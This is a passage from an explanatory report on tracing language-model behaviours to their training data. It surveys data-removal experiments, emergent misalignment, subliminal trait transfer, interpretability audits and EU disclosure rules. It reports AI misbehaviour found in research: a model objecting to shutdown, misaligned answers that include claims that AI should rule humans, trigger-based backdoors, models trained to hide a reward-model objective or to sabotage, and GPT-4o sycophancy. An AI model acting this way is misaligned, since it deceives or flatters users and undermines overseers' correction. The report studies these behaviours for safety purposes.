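Suppose that the model is moving from one stage of learning to another, and that a share π of the sampled settings already belongs to the later stage. The move itself then contributes

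−π(1 − π) × (change in loss on z) × (change in loss on the test text)

If both losses fall by 2 between the stages, the contribution is −0.36 when π is 10% and −1 when π is 50%. Influence can therefore peak halfway through a transition. It can also change sign if training on either text lowers the loss on the other in one stage and raises it in the next.

Lee and colleagues found that the same training example could help a small network at one stage of learning and hurt it at another. The network was learning the properties of animals and plants. While it learned to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made its predictions about sparrows worse. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they retrained the network without "dog" and recorded the losses throughout. They also removed examples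 for short periods only, and this did the most damage when the examples' estimated influence was at its peak.

In Pythia models, the influence between opening and closing brackets also changed sign early in training. The evidence here is mostly observational, although Lee and colleagues found that giving repeated patterns extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads more when they did so as the heads began to form. They warn that opposite effects could cancel when a method adds up an example's effects over a whole training run. A document with a score near zero may therefore have had large effects at two different times.

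To show that data cause a stage of learning, researchers have to change the data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare named things. Its controlled experiments show that the make-up of the pretraining data determines which phases occur and when. The same phases appear in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, which shows that the pattern is common, but the causal evidence comes from the controlled experiments.

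### Choosing between two rules that fit the data

A susceptibility measures how a component of a model would respond to a slight shift in the training data. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses these responses to infer a model's internal structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) explains the smallest case, in which the shift gives a little more weight to one token in one context. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computes these single-token susceptibilities for all 16 attention heads of a 3-million-parameter model. This gives each token a list of 16 numbers, and the paper draws a map that places tokens with similar lists close together.

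Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each component and a column for each piece of data, then for small changes

change in the model's structure = χ × change in the data

so a researcher who wants a particular change in structure can solve for the data:

change in the data = χ⁺ × desired change in structure

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest suitable change. Wang and Murfet used this to choose which tokens to reweight in the 3-million-parameter model's training data. Giving no weight to tokens that continue repeated patterns almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming.

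In their second, more surprising experiment, they trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as "(())" is. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just checking that the two numbers are equal. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

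On the original data, models averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings because most learned to count. Wang and Murfet then added correctly nested strings followed by two extra closing brackets. All 100 models trained on this version learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in an order that mostly broke the nesting rule, raised average accuracy to 49.7%.

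According to the theory used to choose the strings, when two rules have the same loss, training favours the one whose parameters can vary more freely without raising the loss. This holds for an idealised Bayesian learner but is still a hypothesis for ordinary training. Wang and Murfet chose the second set of strings to make counting harder to maintain, but their measurements indicated that the strings worked mainly by making nesting easier. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a straight-line estimate.

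Both rules reject every string in the added sets. The first set contains only correctly labelled examples of badly formed brackets, and nothing in it suggests that training on it would teach a model to accept "))((".

### Removing a fact from the corpus

Nadkarni and colleagues have a procedure for testing which documents teach a model a fact, which they applied to the OLMo 2 models in three steps:

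1. Find the facts that the model first gets right at a certain checkpoint and keeps getting right afterwards.
2. Search the data between that checkpoint and the one before for documents related to those facts.
3. Replace the documents with unrelated ones, return to the earlier checkpoint, and repeat that stretch of training with everything else in the same order.

The researchers started with facts that connect two names, such as France and Paris. In one version, they replaced the documents that contained both names, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the total. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question. In another version, they replaced every document that contained either name, between 17% and 44% of the total, and the models no longer learned the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so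 the loss was specific to the targeted facts.

Documents that mention Paris without France, or France without Paris, must therefore help the model learn the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may link the two names through a chain of documents, or may already have learned part of the fact from earlier data, which they did not change. They also tested the reverse by moving documents that contained both names into an earlier stretch of training, which made the models learn the facts sooner.

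The procedure also works for biases. Two models were more accurate at identifying who a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for that person's job. Swapping the gender of the pronouns in training documents that mentioned those jobs reduced the accuracy gap in both models.

Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers used a keyword search (BM25) and a search that compares meanings to find documents for three multiple-choice tests. The table shows accuracy on the questions that the model had just learned to answer.

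| Model and test | Same data again | Without the keyword matches | Without the meaning matches | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

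Replacing the keyword matches hurt performance more in every row, which is some of the best evidence that keyword search finds documents that actually affect the models. But the models still did far better than the baseline, so neither search found all the documents that mattered.

The first column of figures shows that a single retraining run can mislead. The researchers selected only questions that the original model answered correctly. When they repeated the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, the new model got 10% to 22% of them wrong. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute such differences to small variations in how graphics processors share the computation. If a model retrained without the page no longer answers 1931, an investigator should repeat the run both with and without the page before concluding that removing it caused the change.

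A fact can also survive in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studied models that had learned facts from English text and also trained on Persian. Deleting the Persian sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact did not fully remove the fact from the Persian data. Deleting every mention of its subject came close, and removed 8.5% of the Persian tokens. A control run that deleted nearly as much text at random, but kept the evidence for the facts, indicated that the drop in recall came from the missing evidence, not the smaller corpus.

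### Training on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and hid names throughout the corpus. A program replaced the name of each person, place or organisation with a placeholder such as PERSON184, which stayed the same within a document but was assigned afresh in the next. A model could still learn how sentences about people work, but could no longer connect what different documents said about the same person. The researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the ordinary text and the other on the anonymised version.

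In the 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the model trained on ordinary text answered 34.7% of one set of factual questions correctly, and the model trained on anonymised text answered 3.9%. When the questions came with a passage containing the answer, the anonymised model did better, at 48.5% compared with 43.2%. So hiding names sharply reduced recall of stored facts but not the ability to find facts in a text.

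The first result may overstate the effect of the change in training alone. Cohen and colleagues normally anonymise the questions too, to match the training data, and they report no exception for this test. If they did so here, a question about the capital of France became a question about the capital of an unnamed place, which no model could answer from memory. A cleaner comparison would also test the anonymised model on questions with the names left in.

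The anonymisation was also incomplete. The program missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names, and some descriptions identify a person without a name, such as "the 44th President". Dates and numbers stayed in the text by design. The 1931 opening of a bridge would still appear on the Marlow Ferry page, but the model could not connect that bridge with the town.

### Learning from indirect evidence

When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered the corpus, their models lost most of the grammatical patterns but few of the facts. One reason may be that a rule about "himself" depends on a few words that a filter can find, whereas a model can piece together a fact about Warsaw from many kinds of sentence.

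Models can sometimes learn grammatical patterns from indirect evidence. In an experiment cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus. Models trained on the filtered corpus still learned to accept such phrases, apparently with the help of related constructions. Patil and colleagues filtered several other patterns out of an 83-million-word sample of Wikipedia and also concluded that models can generalise from indirect evidence.

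Oba and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the filtering experiments by adding invented words to the training text. A model learned which pronoun went with a new word when it trained on a sentence in which that word "loves herself", but not when it trained only on indirect clues. The filtering experiments may therefore have left some direct evidence in the corpus, or the models may have used nearby word combinations without learning the rule. Inserting an invented word avoids the problem of leftover evidence, because the researcher knows every sentence that contains the word.

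Models can often guess facts correctly. Christoph and colleagues found that models recalled some facts even when no sentence in the corpus mentioned both names in the fact. They attribute this to the models' general preference for common answers and knowledge of related facts.

Removing evidence for one fact can improve the answer to another. After the filter removed the sentences about Warsaw, some models stopped giving Warsaw as the capital of other countries, and Prague became their top answer for the Czech Republic. A change in accuracy after retraining is an effect of the removed text, but that text may not have stated the answer. If deleting a page about a neighbouring bridge changed the answer for Marlow Ferry, the most likely explanation might be that the model had been confusing the two.

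### Filtering out a whole subject

Removing every document on a subject leaves a model fewer indirect ways to learn about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data can keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full corpus and others on filtered versions. To filter the corpus, they used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a trained classifier to judge the flagged ones.

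The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the hazardous subjects than the other models did, and performed about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed much sooner. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that unlearning methods often hide knowledge that the model still contains.

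The comparison is good evidence that the removed documents, taken together, supplied the knowledge. It doesn't show which documents mattered most, because the researchers removed them all at once. The filters also removed some harmless biology, which may have provided background a model needs to understand the hazardous material. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so filtering removed the knowledge but not the ability to apply it.

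### Changing how the corpus describes AI

It is harder to identify which documents give a model a disposition, such as a willingness to deceive. One hypothesis is that models learn from stories and articles about AI how an AI is supposed to behave. Grosse and colleagues found such a story among the most influential training texts for a response in which an assistant objected to being shut down, but they did not remove any stories and retrain the model.

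In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants made the differences smaller but did not eliminate them.

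So the way a corpus portrays AI can affect how a model behaves. The drop came from adding documents written for the purpose, and including them more often than they would naturally occur, so its size does not measure how much of an ordinary model's behaviour comes from the science fiction already on the web. The tests also describe situations and ask what an AI should do, which is close to what the added documents discuss. An effect on long tasks that never mention AI would be stronger evidence of a general disposition.

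### Emergent misalignment and its controls

In both of those experiments the data had an obvious connection with the result, but emergent misalignment is less predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code. In every example the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it.

The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of such questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended dangerous actions, and others said that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. To find out what in the data was responsible, they changed one aspect at a time:

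| Fine-tuning data | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | The main condition | Misaligned answers on unrelated subjects |
| Secure code | Whether any fine-tuning on code is enough | Almost no misaligned answers |
| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as a security class | Whether the flawed code is enough | Almost no misaligned answers |
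| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt, secure code otherwise | Whether the behaviour can stay hidden | Misaligned answers mainly when the trigger is present |

The third row matters most for tracing the cause. The assistant wrote the same code as in the first row, and only the requests differed. The cause was therefore the combination of an innocent request and a harmful reply. A search for dangerous code could not identify this combination, because it would return the same answers from both data sets.

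These comparisons are experimental evidence, since the researchers started from the same model and chose what it trained on. Their explanation is that a malicious assistant would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user, so the model may have become more like such an assistant in general. The third row supports this explanation, but the experiment measured only what the models said. Testing whether they shared an internal representation of a malicious character required looking inside them.

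### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with several kinds of fine-tuning data, including wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and looked for features that had become more active.

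One feature stood out, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature because the pretraining texts that activated it most strongly included quotations from morally dubious characters. They tested it by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples also largely restored its behaviour, which suggests that the earlier fine-tuning had changed how the model used something it already contained.

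It is tempting to read these results as one causal chain that runs from villains in the pretraining text to bad advice from a chatbot. The evidence for its links differs:

| Link | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bad fine-tuning data make the model misaligned | Fine-tuning the same model on different data | Experimental |
| Bad fine-tuning data make the feature more active | Comparing the model before and after | Experimental |
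| The feature affects misaligned answers | Adding and subtracting it | Experimental |
| Texts about dubious characters formed the feature | Reading the texts that activate it most | Interpretive |

For the third link, steering shows that the feature can produce misaligned answers and that the fine-tuned models partly depend on it, but other features also changed and may contribute. The fourth link is only a match between a feature and some texts. Villains' speeches would activate a feature for malice even if the model had learned about malice from crime reports, arguments on internet forums or history books.

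Testing the fourth link would require pretraining a model without the quotations and checking whether the feature still forms and whether bad advice still has the same effect. Overdetermination is a problem here too, at the scale of a whole corpus. The feature would probably still form, because malicious characters are so common in human writing that plenty of other examples would remain.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

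With emergent misalignment, a careful reader of the fine-tuning data could at least see that the code was insecure. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the data look harmless to any reader. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

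Besides harmless preferences, students picked up misalignment when they trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students that trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher did not become misaligned, which shows that the teacher's misalignment had changed the numbers in some way that caused the effect.

The transfer generally worked only if teacher and student started from the same model. A little mathematics shows why. Let θ₀ be the parameters they share at the start, and d the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated prompt. If J is the matrix of rates at which those outputs change with the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. With squared error as the loss, one training step with learning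 rate η moves the student by

student's step = η JᵀJ d

The dot product of this step with d measures whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

d · (student's step) = η |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. If d came from a training step that strengthened a preference for owls, the student's step will also strengthen that preference or leave it unchanged. The content of the prompt does not matter, as long as d affects the outputs.

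Suppose a model has just two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is a, and its output on number prompts is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 0.1, so its number output also becomes 0.1. The student is trained only to match that output. Gradient descent raises both of its parameters equally until each reaches 0.05, so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls by training only on number data.

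Suppose a student starts from a different point, where its output on number prompts is b − a. Training it to match the same 0.1 gives a = −0.05 and b = 0.05, which weakens its preference for owls. Training on the numbers transfers the trait only if the model's outputs on numbers and on owls depend on the parameters in the same way.

Real students take many training steps, while the proof covers a single small one, and they train on the tokens the teacher chose, not on its exact probabilities. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) studied the second difference in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. They found that most of the transfer depends on a small number of "divergence tokens", places in the output where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. When they excluded those tokens from the training loss, the transfer largely disappeared. Training a single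 early layer was enough to produce the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

This fragility suggests that training one model on another's output will not always pass on traits. But developers often train new models on text from older ones, and the two may descend from the same pretrained model. Filtering that text by its content offers little protection. When Cloud and colleagues asked language models to identify the data that carried a trait, the models could not do so reliably.

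Reading every document in a complete, searchable training corpus may therefore not reveal the cause of a behaviour. A gradient-based score might in principle detect a connection, because it depends on the model's parameters as well as the text, but the effect of any single list of numbers would probably be tiny. The more reliable test, which Cloud and colleagues used as a control, is to train another student on the same kind of data from a teacher without the trait. This requires knowing which model generated the original data and which model that one started from, and neither fact appears in the text.

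## Case reports and blind audits

In the experiments on insecure code and number lists, the researchers chose the training data and then looked for an effect. A developer who notices an odd behaviour in a new model has to work backwards from the behaviour to its cause, through several stages of training and more data than anyone has read. Developers have published a few accounts of such investigations. Researchers have also tested auditors on models with a deliberately planted cause, so that the auditors' answers can be checked.

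### Turning activations into text

In one of these investigations, Anthropic's researchers examined early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. They used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

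The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation, in the place where a fixed prompt would normally have a word, and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation:

activation h → description → reconstructed activation ĥ

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original, while the reconstructor trains to get closer. The researchers measure the result as

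variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, let alone true. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. Many details are still false. For a text about Korean historical records, the description included a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes.

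### English prompts with Russian answers

In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first plausible hint of Russia. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each ending in a different foreign language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser was not just naming languages at random. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the descriptions to mean that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English.

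A later experiment makes it more plausible that a model represents such a thing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it processed English essays by native speakers of nine languages. Under almost every wording of the question, the model identified the writer's first language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself.

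The Anthropic researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign-language prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the replies in the original language. Training on such pairs would encourage the model to guess the user's first language, because traces of Russian in a translated prompt, for example, would help it predict a Russian reply. It might then find similar traces in prompts by people who speak only English.

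The researchers later found training data that matched this description. In the terms used for the Marlow Ferry page, this establishes presence and a match, but not a removal effect. Their account of the case doesn't describe repeating the fine-tuning without the malformed pairs and counting the foreign replies. They write that the data "corroborated" their hypothesis, while the public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), goes further and refers to "training data that caused this".

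The pairs are a very plausible cause, because they demonstrate the fault directly and the researchers predicted them before finding them. Retraining without the pairs would show how much of the fault they explain. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the suspect preference pairs from OLMo 2's training data, over a third of the harmful answers remained.

The autoencoder's contribution is also hard to judge. A developer who sees Russian replies to English prompts could search the fine-tuning data for similar examples without looking inside the model. In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although it kept calculating 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and used the autoencoder to investigate.

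### When the source is a reward

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that it investigated mainly by comparing model versions, outputs and rewards. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and it began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum.

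The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Returning to the earlier version restored more balanced answers, so something in the update caused the sycophancy. But the rollback reversed every change at once, and OpenAI offers only an "early assessment" that each may have played a part. The changes had looked beneficial when tested separately. Perhaps no single change was enough to make the model sycophantic, whereas either of the two Marlow Ferry pages was enough to produce the wrong date. Testing this would require training versions with different combinations of the changes, and even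 three changes make eight combinations.

The second account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When the habit grew again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

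The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with these words. Perhaps the reward was higher for playful writing in general, and playful answers used these words more often. Either way, training on it would make the words more common.

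The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs produced without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward makes the model use a phrase more often, and the model's outputs then become training examples that reinforce the habit. A corpus search would have found the goblins in these examples, but the investigator might have stopped there and missed the reward that helped produce them.

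OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This shows that the personality's instructions mattered, but it does not test the reward's effect, since the model had already trained with that reward. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions. A successor that did not mention goblins would support OpenAI's explanation, but it would not show how much the reward and the examples each contributed, because OpenAI removed both together.

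All these accounts come from developers reporting on their own models. OpenAI admits mistakes in both of its accounts, which makes them more credible, but outsiders cannot repeat the investigations unless a developer gives them access or is required to allow an independent audit. Developers also have less reason to publish an investigation that found nothing, so the published cases show that developers can sometimes find a likely source, but not how often they succeed.

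### Audits with a known answer

In 2025 Marks and colleagues created a test that also makes failures visible. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers during reinforcement learning. They then asked teams who did not know the objective to find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model whose training data included synthetic documents about an invented academic paper. The paper was supposedly from the University of Oxford and listed 52 biases of reward models, including a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

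The teams could question the model, use interpretability tools and analyse training data, depending on their access. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams identified the hidden objective, but their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One team's failure is weak evidence of how much any one kind of access helps, because teams differ in skill and cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

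Researchers can repeat the test with AI agents as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. It often stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Data search and interpretability tools were both important to these successes, but the interpretability tool also depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the planted documents, but failed with one trained without them. The first autoencoder may have served largely to search for incriminating text.

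They therefore trained a natural language autoencoder on generic text only, and used a newer AI agent as the auditor. Anthropic reports that agents with this tool, but without access to the model's training data, found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found autoencoder descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name, which would lead an investigator to the planted documents.

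This helps an auditor who has the model but not its data, though at least 85% of attempts still failed. The researchers also had help that an ordinary auditor would lack. They placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had been trained on the same planted documents. It might have named the Oxford study because of that training, not because the activation contained it. The name would still help an auditor looking for the training source, but it would not show what the audited model was using when it wrote the recipe.

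An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can also compare the two versions, a method called model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared next-token scores and picked out words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" that correspond to planted biases.

### How much the training data helped

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also varied which data the agents could search. Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the planted documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data did worse, because they assumed the cause was in those later stages and looked mainly there. The natural language autoencoder helped this second group but not the first.

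Access to the data thus helped most when the cause had distinctive wording and the agent searched the right stage of training. A keyword search would probably find the Marlow Ferry page too, but it would not help trace a preference for owls that a model had learned from lists of numbers.

Planted causes may also be easier to find than natural ones. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were substantially easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. The model that Marks and colleagues built also learned its beliefs about reward models from synthetic documents, so auditors may succeed more often with it than they would with a model that acquired its objective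 naturally.

An agent that could only chat with the AuditBench models identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which generated a wide range of prompts for the model, raised this above 50%. Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without improving the agent's results, because the agent used the tool too rarely or didn't recognise which evidence mattered.

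These tests measure whether auditors find a real fault. Auditors can also raise false alarms, which matters when an investigator expects to find something. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

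### Whether the descriptions explain anything

A description can help the reconstructor recover an activation without explaining it correctly, an objection Šekrst and Geld (2026) make in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that trigger the activation, then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score, and a false account of the activation's purpose could score as well as a true one.

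*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev with a similar system, and the results fit this argument. The system's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied directly to the activations, classified them better.

The verbaliser might also work out what text the model was processing and paraphrase it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalisers on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions, so they did more than copy the text, but the verbalisers could still have guessed the word from the hints.

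Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better evidence from interventions. They gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. They edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activation, and applied that change to the model. The model chose odd numbers more often than after a random change. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but point out that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The activation could equally represent the task's instructions or a belief about rewards.

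They recommend testing a sample of the explanations by intervention, reporting claims about an activation's purpose separately from the details that identify it, and publishing the rate of false claims. They also argue that developers most need independent checks for problems such as strategic deception, where these checks are least available because nobody knows the true answer in a production model.

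The objection matters less when the description is used only as a clue to the training data. In the language-switching case, the malformed pairs exist whether or not the model "suspected" anything about the user, and researchers could test their effect by retraining the model. The objection matters more to an auditor who cannot search the training data and must rely on the description.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an autoencoder's descriptions reveal what a model would have done under different conditions. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, followed by one question with the mark beside a wrong option. If the model got that question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. They then asked another model to judge from the description whether the mark had influenced the original answer.

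Performance on this task did not improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped, although they improved most other results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoder descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predicting the effect of different training data is probably harder, because different data could change the whole model as well as its response to one prompt.

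## What regulators can ask for and check

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to publish about the faults in their models. A regulator can compel answers, but only where a legal duty applies. Most duties that concern training data require companies to describe the data, examine it or delete it. A regulator enforcing them would usually ask whether the Marlow Ferry page was in the corpus, because the law seldom requires companies to determine whether the model would have answered differently without it.

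### The public summary of training content

Under the European Union's AI Act, any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content it used for training, even if it releases the model as open source. General-purpose models are the versatile models behind chatbots and many other products. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025. For models that were on the market before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

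Companies must fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, but in little detail. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". For text, a company ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus a thousand times smaller. The company must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of internet domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. It need not disclose individual works or the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

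The owner of the Marlow Ferry page would probably learn nothing from such a summary. A small local history site may well be outside the top 10%. If the company obtained the page from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, it would have to name the archive but not the site, because the list of domains covers only scraping by the company or on its behalf. The European Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can check whether a company has completed the template correctly, but will not check whether it trained on a particular work.

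The summary could be more useful for tracing traits that pass between models through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, because an investigator then needs to know which models were involved. Companies must name any general-purpose model on the market whose output they trained on, and any such model they modified to make their own. They only have to describe unreleased models in general terms. They do not have to describe what their rewards favour, so a summary would not have revealed the reward that OpenAI linked to ChatGPT's goblins.

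Early compliance was patchy. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries and failed only one, for Microsoft's Phi model. The Swiss model Apertus got top marks. In March 2026 they found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Mozilla supported their research, and some of them had already argued publicly for disclosure, but it is easy to verify that the summaries are missing. Their grades measure how complete and useful a summary is, and checking whether it is true would require the data.

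### Documentation, requests and evaluations

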